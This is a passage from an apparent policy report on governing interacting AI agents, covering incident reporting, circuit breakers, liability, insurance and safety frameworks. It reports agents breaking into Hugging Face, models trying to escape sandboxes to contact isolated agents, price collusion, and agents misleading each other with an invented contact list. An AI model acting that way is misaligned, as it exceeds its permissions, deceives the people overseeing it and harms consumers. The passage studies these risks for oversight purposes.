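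It would also collect near misses, which Article 73 does not cover because they have not caused serious harm. For example, the OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board before the Hugging Face intrusion would have had somewhere outside the company to report it.

A voluntary reporting system like aviation's may work less well in AI. Pilots have a strong personal interest in safety because they are on board the aircraft, while an AI engineer may risk their job by revealing an employer's secrets. Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity if only two companies sell the product. Because reports are voluntary, their number does not measure how often a problem occurs.

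Protection for companies could also hurt victims if it kept evidence out of court. Lawmakers could protect the written report but not the underlying logs, so that victims could still obtain the logs and sue. Another model is European aviation law, which requires reports of serious events, accepts voluntary reports of smaller ones, and protects staff who report honest mistakes but not those who acted with gross negligence.

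Confidential reporting depends on someone inside a company noticing the problem. At the petrol stations, perhaps no employee knew that competitors' software was helping keep margins high. The economists could find the pattern because German law requires stations to disclose their prices. Outsiders would have no comparable data on agents that negotiate prices in private messages.

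## Circuit breakers, limits on deployment and liability

Most incident reports arrive hours or days after the harm, and agents can do a lot of damage in that time. Circuit breakers are meant to act sooner, by automatically halting or slowing activity once a measured quantity passes a set limit. If circuit breakers and other limits on how companies train and deploy agents fail, liability law determines who pays for the harm.

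### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

American shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, according to Hammond and colleagues. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote that account at length in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trading records.

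At 2.32 p.m., when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. The company used a program set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

This rule makes a program sell slowly in a quiet market. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and resold them, which added to the volume. To take invented figures, if volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, a program with a 9 per cent target raises its sales from 900 a minute to 7,200. Volume during the crash reached nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

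By 2.45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini's price had fallen by 5.1 per cent. Buyers' waiting orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange did not execute them. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose by 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

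The pause did not cover individual shares, and some kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40.

Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 Flash Crash but made it worse by taking the last available orders ahead of slower traders. They recommend more short pauses, each followed by an auction to restart trading in an orderly way. Prices recovered quickly after a pause during the crash, which is consistent with this advice, though buyers might have returned without it.

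### The rules for American stock markets now

The United States had circuit breakers for the whole stock market in 2010, but the crash did not trigger them. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2022), the order that made the current rules permanent, explains that the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall and the market fell by 9 per cent. Even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold did not apply after 2.30 p.m., two minutes before the fund began to sell.

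Regulators approved new circuit breaker thresholds in 2012. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the SEC's guide for investors, explains what happens when the S&P 500 falls below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3.25 p.m. | From 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 per cent | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

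Individual shares have their own circuit breakers, which regulators first tried in June 2010, according to the SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Each share must now trade within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 5 per cent either way for some shares and wider for others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

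The market-wide breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020. Exchanges stopped trading in all of the more than 9,000 shares and similar securities in time, but about 5,000 options trades went through late and the exchanges had to cancel them. The SEC found that the breakers had worked as designed and did not appear to have harmed the market. The New York Stock Exchange believed they had calmed prices, but the SEC called the evidence for this "not conclusive". Even in finance, the evidence that circuit breakers can stop trading is stronger than the evidence that stopping it helps.

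Thresholds also go out of date. The first market-wide halt, in October 1997, followed a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which by then was a drop of only 4.5 per cent. Prices fell further once trading resumed. Regulators replaced the fixed number of points with percentages the following year.

### Why agents on the internet are harder to halt

Stock exchanges have one index to watch and can refuse to complete trades, and regulators know who runs each exchange. Usually none of these conditions holds for agents spread across the internet.

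No single number shows whether a population of agents is in trouble. A 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 is bad news for most investors, but a tenfold rise in messages between shopping agents could mean a panic or an ordinary holiday sale.

Agents' transactions do not all pass through a single venue. A developer can cut off agents that run on its servers, and a marketplace can refuse their orders, but neither can stop agents elsewhere. If the marketplace halts sales, a buyer's agent may make the same deal by email. Similarly, the pause in E-mini trading during the Flash Crash did not protect individual shares.

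Finally, a circuit breaker needs someone to operate it. Before each trading halt in March 2020, exchanges and regulators joined a conference call that stayed open until all trading had resumed. There is no equivalent list of people to call for agents on the open internet. The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share, and the power to halt the agents decreases as shared governance does.

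| Setting | Who could halt the agents | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs all the agents | The organisation | Actions already under way outside it |
| Several organisations use a platform with agreed rules | The platform's operator | Deals the agents make elsewhere |
| Agents meet on the open internet | Nobody can halt all of them, but developers and websites can block some | Most other activity |

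A circuit breaker for all AI agents is currently unrealistic, but one for a single company's agents or a single marketplace is much more practical.

### What a platform could measure

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests watching for a sudden rise in transactions between agents, a group taking an unusually large share of a resource, or a burst of new agent-made tools. In response, the platform would first raise fees or cap requests for the fastest agents, and in the worst case it would pause all nonessential activity. Someone would have to identify the problem before full operation resumed.

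Kirilenko and colleagues, who studied the Flash Crash, oppose taxes and fees on fast traders because they expect the traders to pass the cost on and the least sophisticated investors to pay the most. Fees on fast agents call for similar caution, since those agents could pass the cost on by charging slower ones more.

Shared resources are a good place to start setting limits because they are easy to measure and often have an owner. The Gradient Institute researchers describe a company whose agents share a daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. No agent has a reason to save any, so the allowance runs out early and none of them can continue. The company could slow every agent once they had together used 70 per cent of the allowance, and accept only urgent requests after 90 per cent. The researchers also cite simulations by Piatti and others in which language models shared a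 fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have made it last.

A marketplace could also suspend sellers' agents whose prices rise together. This is a weaker signal, since prices also rise together when costs go up.

*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, sets default limits that people can change. An agent may use tools at most 40 times per task, and agents may exchange at most 120 messages per subtask. The system also freezes an agent whose reasoning departs from its instructions by more than two standard deviations of ordinary behaviour.

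The two-standard-deviation limit could stop many agents that are working properly. If ordinary departures follow a bell curve, about 2.3 per cent of checks on a normal agent would exceed the limit. In a task with 40 independent checks, a normal agent would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one freeze. A limit of four standard deviations would reduce that chance to about one in 800 but would miss smaller departures.

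Platforms also have to decide whether to publish their limits. The Gradient Institute researchers recommend hiding them so that agents cannot stay just below them. Stock exchanges publish theirs, so traders can plan for a halt and anyone can check that the exchange followed its rules. An agent platform could publish what it measures and what happens after a breach, but disclose the exact limits only to an auditor.

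### The harm of a false halt

A halt also stops useful work. An agent that freezes after paying for a delivery but before sending the address may leave its principal with neither the money nor the goods. If the agent orders medicine for a hospital, stopping it could do more harm than the fault that triggered the breaker. Exempting essential work would help, but someone has to decide in advance which agents qualify, and attackers will want their own agents exempted.

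Suppose a halt costs C dollars whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents H dollars of harm if it is. If p is the probability that the alarm is real, the halt is worthwhile on average when

p × H > C

If a 15-minute pause costs a marketplace $50,000 and could prevent $5 million in fraud, the operator should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 1 per cent. If the same pause would interrupt medical deliveries and cost $2 million, the chance would need to exceed 40 per cent. This favours responding in stages, because a platform can justify a cheap slowdown on much weaker evidence than a full stop.

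People can also trigger a breaker on purpose. A seller could flood a rival's agents with messages during a busy sale so that the platform suspends them. Agents that expect a halt might trigger it by rushing to finish their trades first. The restart is also risky because thousands of waiting agents could act in the same second. A platform could readmit them in small groups, which would serve the same purpose as the auctions that Kirilenko and colleagues recommend.

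### Limits on how developers train agents

Hammond and colleagues suggest caution about training that rewards deception, because agents that compete in training learn to exploit each other's weaknesses, and each improvement pressures the others to adapt. In an experiment by Baker and others (2019), agents playing hide-and-seek developed sophisticated ways to use tools and cooperate. In another, by Blumenkamp and Prorok (2021), an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel.

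Those agents were far simpler than current ones. Fu and others (2023) found that repeated play and self-criticism made language models bargain more aggressively in a simple negotiation game. None of this shows that a model trained to win negotiations will deceive people in other tasks. A closely related question, which Hammond and colleagues list as open, is whether agents rewarded for outperforming others are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded only for their own results.

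A general ban on competitive training would also rule out useful methods. AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, learned partly by playing against itself. Agents may also need to train with hostile partners to learn how to resist them. A narrower standard could let developers train bargaining agents but require them to penalise false statements and then test whether the agents deceive people in unrelated tasks.

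Hammond and colleagues mention several other limits, mainly for safety-critical systems. A regulator could require agents to return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour crosses a threshold, or require companies to stagger updates so that many agents do not change at once. It could also cap the number of agents that interact, or charge more at busy times, as some cities do with road traffic. These ideas are still untested on advanced agents.

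### A human power to stop agents

Hammond and colleagues describe a case from the 2003 Iraq war in which an automated American missile defence system targeted a British plane. The system's operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted it and did not intervene, and both people on the plane died.

A stop button therefore helps only if the person in charge has enough time and information to question what the machine is doing. A minute was too short in that case, and the E-mini pause lasted five seconds. For fast systems, it makes more sense to halt the agents automatically and have a person decide when they may restart.

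Some principals will not want a stop button, because a threat or promise is more convincing if nobody can withdraw it. This is why the Soviet Union built a system to launch nuclear weapons even if its leaders were dead. A company could similarly gain an advantage in negotiations by using an agent that it visibly cannot overrule. Because such commitments also endanger others, Hammond and colleagues suggest using regulation and technical safeguards to limit where agents may make them.

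### Open-weight models and national borders

Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that all these limits are hard to enforce on open-weight models. Anyone with suitable computers can remove the safeguards from their copy of a model and train it further, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

Borders also limit regulators, who can order a halt only where they have authority over someone involved. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for coordinated international oversight, but note that progress has been slow.

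These doubts apply more to limits on training than to limits on access. A marketplace can refuse an order regardless of which model the buyer's agent uses or where it runs. Governments can also regulate banks, telephone companies and power grids within their borders, and agents need such services to do much of the harm that worries researchers.

### Is anyone liable for one agent's act?

Suppose a warehouse loses $1 million of frozen food in a power cut because three companies' agents make mistakes. The energy company's agent turns off the cooling to save electricity, the alarm company's agent dismisses the temperature warning, and the repair company's agent sends the engineer to the wrong address. Before a court can divide the loss, it has to decide whether anyone is liable for each agent's mistake.

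Under American negligence law, the warehouse generally has to show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused foreseeable harm. The energy company might reply that it had tested its agent properly and could not have expected this decision. If the agent's developer can say the same, perhaps neither is liable.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt warns that companies could point to their agents' autonomy to escape responsibility, and that a rule that bases responsibility on control could even reward them for failing to control their agents. The paper cites a principle from Ayres and Balkin that would prevent this: people should not owe others less care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

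Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable, because other defences remain open. The energy company could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

The warehouse would also have to find out what went wrong, because the cause may determine whom to sue. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) lists seven reasons why an agent may break the rules, including a faulty model, wrong data in the request, a malicious user, an attack by another agent and unplanned interactions.

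*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal can be liable for carelessly assigning a task to an agent, but usually not for assigning too many tasks. A company that keeps adding agents may therefore increase the risk of a bad interaction without making any assignment that a court would call careless.

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, a victim has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while the previous rules still apply to older ones.

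When courts decide whether a product is defective, the directive requires them to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people may connect to it. An agent that works well alone but fails dangerously with common partners could therefore count as defective, which gives developers a reason to run interaction evaluations. But only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses, so neither the warehouse company nor drivers who overpaid for petrol could use these rules.

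### How several companies share the loss

Suppose the court finds all three companies liable and assigns 50 per cent of the fault to the energy company, 30 per cent to the alarm company and 20 per cent to the repair company, which is insolvent. Under joint and several liability, the warehouse can claim its whole loss from any one of them, whereas under several liability each company owes only its own share.

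| | Share of fault | Most the warehouse can claim under joint and several liability | Most it can claim under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy company | 50 per cent | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Alarm company | 30 per cent | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |
| Repair company (insolvent) | 20 per cent | Nothing in practice | Nothing in practice |
| Total the warehouse recovers | | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

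The warehouse cannot collect more than $1 million in total. Under joint and several liability, the two solvent companies must cover the missing $200,000. If they split it in proportion to their fault, the energy company pays $625,000 altogether and the alarm company $375,000. Under several liability, the warehouse bears the $200,000 itself.

Joint and several liability gives companies a reason to check that their agents deal only with careful partners who can pay. But it can also be harsh. In an example from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a wealthy company that is 1 per cent at fault may have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. Large companies might therefore refuse to deal with small companies' agents.

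Many American states compromise by making a company liable for the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50 or 51 per cent. In the warehouse example, the energy company would owe the full $1 million under a 50 per cent threshold but only $500,000 under a 51 per cent threshold. Such small differences in the threshold are hard to defend when nobody can measure an agent's contribution precisely.

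Victims can also lose money because jurors blame the AI system itself, which cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, from a set that included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. At first, 36 per cent of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them this was not allowed and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the company that had deployed the AI and the person who had used it. Participants moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

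The researchers suggest making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim, because courts normally deduct the victim's own share of the blame from the damages first. The participants decided alone, while real jurors discuss a case together, and each case involved a single AI system. With several agents, there could be more blame to reassign.

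Nguyen and colleagues report that in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision, Colorado's 2026 AI law instead divides fault among developers and deployers according to their relative share. This looks closer to several liability, under which victims bear the risk that a company cannot pay.

### When agents choose other agents

The three companies involved at the warehouse were at least easy to identify. Anita Srinivasan, then a law student, argues in a 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that laws such as AB 316 assume a person chose a particular AI system. But an agent may hand part of its task to another company's agent, which then uses a third, even though no one approved that combination.

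Srinivasan identifies problems with applying several legal doctrines to multi-agent systems. American product law has rules for a company that assembles a product from other companies' parts, but in these systems an agent chooses the parts while it is working. Employers are responsible for what their workers do on the job, but this rule is harder to apply when no principal authorised the last agent in the chain. Joint liability could work in theory, but the victim first needs records showing what each agent contributed.

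*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* raises a more basic objection, which better records would not fully answer. When one compromised agent sets off a cascade through many well-behaved ones, a court may find no cause close enough to the harm. Agents may collude without anyone intending it. Two models may do damage together while each works as its maker specified, so neither is defective. Some harms, like the rise in German petrol margins, show up only in statistics, so no single customer can prove a loss.

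Besides records and identifiers, Srinivasan wants lawmakers to say how companies share liability when their agents combine without human approval. One of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. In the earlier example of the café that paid $60,000 for chairs, the furniture maker's agent brought in the payment agent, so the developer of the furniture maker's agent would have to pay or prove that the fault lay elsewhere. The café would at least know whom to sue, but the presumption would not help the warehouse, where no agent coordinated the others, or drivers whose petrol stations only reacted to each other's prices.

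### Insurers are excluding AI losses

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 list of actions includes using insurance to reward responsible behaviour. An insurer could charge a company less if it tests its agents with other agents and limits what its own agents can spend. This works only if insurers are willing to cover the risk.

Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. These steps do not show how many policies now exclude AI, and companies may still be able to buy separate cover.

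Shared models are one reason for insurers to be cautious. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 in a year because of an agent, so it expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will usually be within about $2 million of that. If all the companies use the same model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years but has a 1 per cent chance each year of owing $1 billion. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more in reserve and has to charge for it.

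An insurer could cap its total payout for failures of any one model, or ask customers which models they use and spread its policies across different models. It would also need loss records to tell safe companies from careless ones, and few exist so far for groups of agents. Until then, insurers may charge everyone a similar price or refuse cover, and neither rewards a company for being careful.

Exclusions also weaken liability as an incentive. Without cover, a small company that cannot pay a large claim has less to lose from taking risks, and the victim or the other defendants bear the cost. If the repair company's policy had covered its agent, the insurer could have paid the missing $200,000. Governments could require insurance for agents that handle large payments or control equipment, as many do for cars, but if insurers still refused to sell it, the requirement would in effect ban those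 agents.

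## What developers' frameworks and safety institutes' guidance have adopted

Liability and insurance mostly affect a developer after something has gone wrong. A frontier safety framework can affect it earlier, by making a model's release depend on a test result. A developer can use its framework to name the harm that interacting agents might do, to require a test for it, or to state which results would delay a model. A rule about delays could cost the developer months of sales, which is much more than it would cost to name a risk.

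### OpenAI's rules since the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability that could lead to severe harm, one of which is biology and chemistry. Such categories apply to groups of agents only if testers measure what the agents can do together.

OpenAI wrote the other document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It describes how OpenAI manages catastrophic risks under California's SB 53 and is also the public summary of the safety framework OpenAI keeps under the European code of practice. The European code gives OpenAI more reason to consider interactions because, unlike the Californian law, it mentions collusion and miscoordination.

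In August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced it would revise its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A competitor that skipped such monitoring would have lower costs, which is the collective action problem Hammond and colleagues described.

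Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in OpenAI's monitoring, classifiers (programs that sort activity into types) first flag anything suspicious, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage deception, reward hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. These measures target individual agents, but agents less inclined to cheat should also be less likely to cheat together.

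OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closer to what multi-agent risk researchers want. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review between stages. During research, teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously attack the company's test environment, looking for ways to escape the sandbox, reach the internet and contact agents that OpenAI has kept apart from them.

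This is a kind of interaction evaluation that targets the failure that led to the July intrusion. The results should also influence OpenAI's decisions. At each stage, the company assesses whether its combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access, and a finding that isolated agents could contact each other would be evidence that they are not. OpenAI has already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

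But the test checks only for contact that should not happen, whereas a shopping agent has to contact sellers' agents to be useful. An agent could pass the test and still join a price cartel when it meets competitors. A blog post is also a weaker commitment than a rule in a framework that the law requires the company to publish.

Other developers have researched groups of agents. Anthropic published its experiments on collusion and sabotage among Claude agents separately from its system cards, and Google DeepMind is contributing to the $10 million funding call. Such findings reliably affect releases only if a company has decided in advance which results would delay a model.

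### Australia's three tiers

The Australian AI Safety Institute's main contribution is a report of 10 August 2026 by the Gradient Institute for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The report classifies multi-agent systems by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers on a marketplace do. In open environments, agents interact without a central authority, and an agent may have no way to find out who it is dealing with.

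A company moves between tiers by choosing where to use its agents, regardless of how capable they are. It can also move without noticing. For example, if a shop builds a help desk for human customers, all the agents belong to the shop. Once a customer sends a personal agent to ask for a refund, the system includes an agent the shop does not control.

The Gradient Institute researchers examine four tasks that become harder with each tier. The table summarises what an organisation can do about each.

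| Task | One organisation controls all agents | Several organisations share rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace an action to an agent and its principal | Search its own logs | Join signed logs from several companies through a shared identity system | Identify only agents whose owners use compatible voluntary standards |
| Keep agents within their authority | Set and withdraw every agent's permissions | Control its own agents, and agree on a waiting period before deals become final | Control its own agents, and cap their spending and number |
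| Watch what agents do | Observe the whole system | Observe its own agents, and contribute to shared monitoring | Observe its own agents |
| Test the system | Run all the agents together in a sandbox | Hold joint tests, or simulate the other companies' agents | Have testers play hostile strangers |

### What can go wrong at each tier

Agents can mislead each other even when one organisation controls them all. In its summary of the report, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The others took the file as evidence that the list had existed and recently been damaged. They all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them there had never been a list.

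One remedy is the structured handoff, in which agents pass information to each other in a form with fixed fields. The Gradient Institute researchers give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on in an ordinary sentence, the booking agent may assume the traveller is an executive and buy a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the booking agent finds the departure airport and cabin class fields empty and asks for the missing details.

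The researchers consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical measures at this tier. They cite a study by Cemri and others that found that miscoordination between agents caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. But a structured handoff makes it easier to notice a missing fact than a false one, so it might not have exposed the invented contact list.

People also struggle to supervise agents that work faster than a person can read. The researchers suggest limiting how many decisions each person reviews, and adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors in a quiet week but only nine in a busy one, they probably have too much to review. When staff stop an agent, the stop signal should also reach any agents it has launched. A time limit on each agent is a backup if the signal fails.

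Under federated governance, some remedies depend on other companies. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware, and the agent negotiates with a supplier's agent for several days. During the negotiation, the company corrects the limit to $10,000, the amount it should have been. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

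The company can fix part of this problem itself by making its agent check the limit again before closing a deal. It cannot impose a cooling-off period on the supplier, which may already have set stock aside, so the marketplace would have to include one in its rules. The researchers suggest that such rules could also require members to take part in joint tests and report incidents to each other. They compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine despite involving two national regulators because both countries follow a common framework.

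The researchers advise treating every unknown agent in an open environment as potentially hostile. A company can give its agent a narrow job and few tools, so that a stranger who manipulates it gains little. Or it can use a more capable agent that deals only with agents whose owners follow the same voluntary standards and can prove it. The researchers call the second approach polycentric governance, because several independent authorities share the work that a single regulator would otherwise do. It relies on registries and other services that mostly do not exist yet.

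Moltbook, the social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers traced them to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of roughly 88 agents per person. This makes unfamiliar agents hard to judge, because if a reputation system counts every agent's recommendation equally, one person can supply many recommendations that appear to come from different people.

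Test results also go out of date faster in an open environment. A booking agent may pass its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, then compete with dozens of new ones for the same tables six months later.

### The gaps that nobody fills

The Gradient Institute researchers also identify problems that no existing organisation is in a position to solve alone:

- No widely trusted body issues agent IDs for the open internet, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that an ID is no longer valid.
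- No reputation system in use both resists fake identities and corrects for language models' habit of giving praise more weight than criticism.
- No operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.
- Nobody can see enough of the open internet to notice when a few agents are gaining unusual power or abilities.
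- Companies discover many failures internally, but no shared database collects them.

The researchers describe the gaps in open environments as collective action problems. Closing them would take standards, funding or someone to bring the parties together, none of which a single company can provide.

Their report identifies gaps but does not rank them by priority or estimate the cost of closing them. It makes no policy recommendations and leaves the question of where governments should intervene to regulators and legal scholars. The department states that publishing the report does not commit the government to any course of action.

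Some of the gaps need government action more than others. A non-profit could issue agent IDs, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites. But only lawmakers or courts can decide whether a marketplace that halts trading in good faith must compensate the companies affected.

Another Australian body, the National AI Centre, has turned the findings into voluntary advice. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026), written for the Centre, recommends that organisations evaluate their agents together as a system. Before their agents interact, companies should agree on safeguards, monitoring and when to alert a person. Organisations whose agents deal with unknown parties should limit what those agents can access internally.

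### Are multi-agent systems still too rare to matter?

The Gradient Institute researchers consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups in mid-2026 and concluded that organisations rarely connect agents deliberately. Many had several agents but had not linked them. Where agents did work in sequence, one typically passed a customer's query to another and took no further part, so often only one agent was active at a time.

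This is a good reason to delay the most expensive requirements. A company whose only agent extracts figures from invoices would learn little from thousands of runs with competitors' agents. Regulators could also waste money on rules for markets that never develop.

The researchers' finding is a weaker reason to delay everything, because they thank only ten people for advice on industry practice and describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. The finding also concerns connections that companies make on purpose, whereas nobody at OpenAI had planned for the agents in the July intrusion to work together. Programming tools already launch teams of agents to divide up a task, and some consumers send their own agents to services that companies built for people.

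The cost of waiting matters too. Suppose that there is a probability p that society will need some piece of shared infrastructure, such as a register of agent IDs, and that adding it later would cost k times as much as building it now. Building early is then cheaper on average when

p × k > 1

If adding the register later would cost five times as much, it is worth building early if the chance of needing it exceeds 20 per cent. The Gradient Institute researchers expect some infrastructure to become expensive or even impossible to add once agents operate at scale, but they do not estimate how many times more it would cost to add later.

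The calculation leaves out the harm that could happen during the delay, which would strengthen the case for acting early. It also leaves out the risk that a standard written before anyone knows how agents will trade will need replacing. Cheap and adaptable measures, such as better logs and a list of emergency contacts, are therefore the safest to adopt first.

### Singapore's research agenda and ten principles

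*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out in July, after a meeting Singapore organised in May. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These staff took part as individuals, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything.

The main report, the Singapore document, is a research agenda and states that it is not a policy document. Its priorities include attacking groups of agents to find weaknesses, building systems to identify agents, and monitoring groups of deployed agents to detect and stop coordinated misuse. These closely match the proposals of Hammond and colleagues. Alan Chan, who co-wrote their 2025 report, also contributed to the Singapore document, so the agreement is not fully independent.

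A companion report on managing the risks of agents is more practical. Its ten principles follow the life of an agent:

| Stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege (giving an agent no more access than it needs), traceable identity, auditability |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight |

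For each principle, the paper describes rules or guidance in places such as the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, along with technical practices from industry. The principles include multi-agent stability, which concerns the behaviour of groups of agents, alongside access controls and human oversight.

The Singapore Consensus describes some of the principles as well established, with tools that work across companies, but it describes practice for multi-agent systems as still an area of research. An auditor can check for least privilege by comparing an agent's permissions with what its job requires. There is no equally settled way to check that a group of agents will remain stable, so two companies could both claim to follow the stability principle after doing very different amounts of work.

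Several of the better-understood principles would also help with groups of agents. Traceable identity supports agent IDs, auditability gives investigators records to compare, and any circuit breaker requires interruptibility. A company can therefore make progress before researchers agree on how to measure stability. The paper also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

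Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also released guidance for organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The Gradient Institute researchers list it among reputable guidance on governing single agents, which they treat as the starting point for governing groups.

### British regulators rely on existing law

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together four British regulators, for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, is not official policy, but the regulators can already enforce laws that apply to agents. All four agree that AI agents fall under existing rules, and that a company remains responsible for obeying the law when its agents act autonomously.

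Suppose a customer's agent asks a shop's agent for a refund, and a payment company's agent rejects the request because of an error earlier in the chain. The shop cannot avoid its duties to the customer by blaming the software. But the DRCF regulators recognise that the customer may not know which company to complain to, and that the companies may struggle to work out whose agent made the mistake. They suggest that mapping such systems could help. In future, "transparency agents" might also record dealings between other agents.

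The regulators discuss collusion and harm that arises from a network as a whole, and they cite the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report. In experiments, agents built on language models have repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The regulators point out that all these results come from controlled or simulated settings.

Some businesses told the DRCF that monitoring every step of a multi-agent decision is impractical, and asked regulators to focus on outputs and outcomes. This would work for a rejected refund, because the customer can see the result. It would work less well for collusion, where each price may look reasonable on its own and only a comparison across sellers reveals the problem.

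Data protection law sets one of the clearer binding duties: an organisation must involve a person when its agents process personal information and make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Competition and Markets Authority's advice on consumer law is less strict. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, the authority expects traders to have people regularly review their agents' performance and to correct faults promptly. These reviews are only guidance on how to comply, but consumer law itself is binding, so a shop whose agents mislead customers can break the law whether or not it tested them together.

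The Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees financial services, offers companies a sandbox for experiments and a programme for testing AI at deployment. It plans to publish an evaluation of the testing programme by the end of March 2027. If it let several companies' agents into one sandbox, it could run the joint tests that developers have not organised.

On 30 October, the four regulators published a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). It covers personal AI agents, the regulators' current work on them and how existing law applies. The Australian report does not analyse cases where two consumers' agents deal with each other and no organisation governs either, so British regulators may be the first to face some of these cases.

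### Adoption by proposal

Public bodies and developers have adopted the researchers' proposals mostly as research priorities or voluntary practices. The binding duties mainly concern incident reporting and liability, and lawmakers wrote most of them with a single company or system in mind. In the table, a legal duty counts if it already applies or has a start date.

| Proposal | Research priority or suggestion | Voluntary practice or guidance | Binding duty |
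|---|---|---|---|
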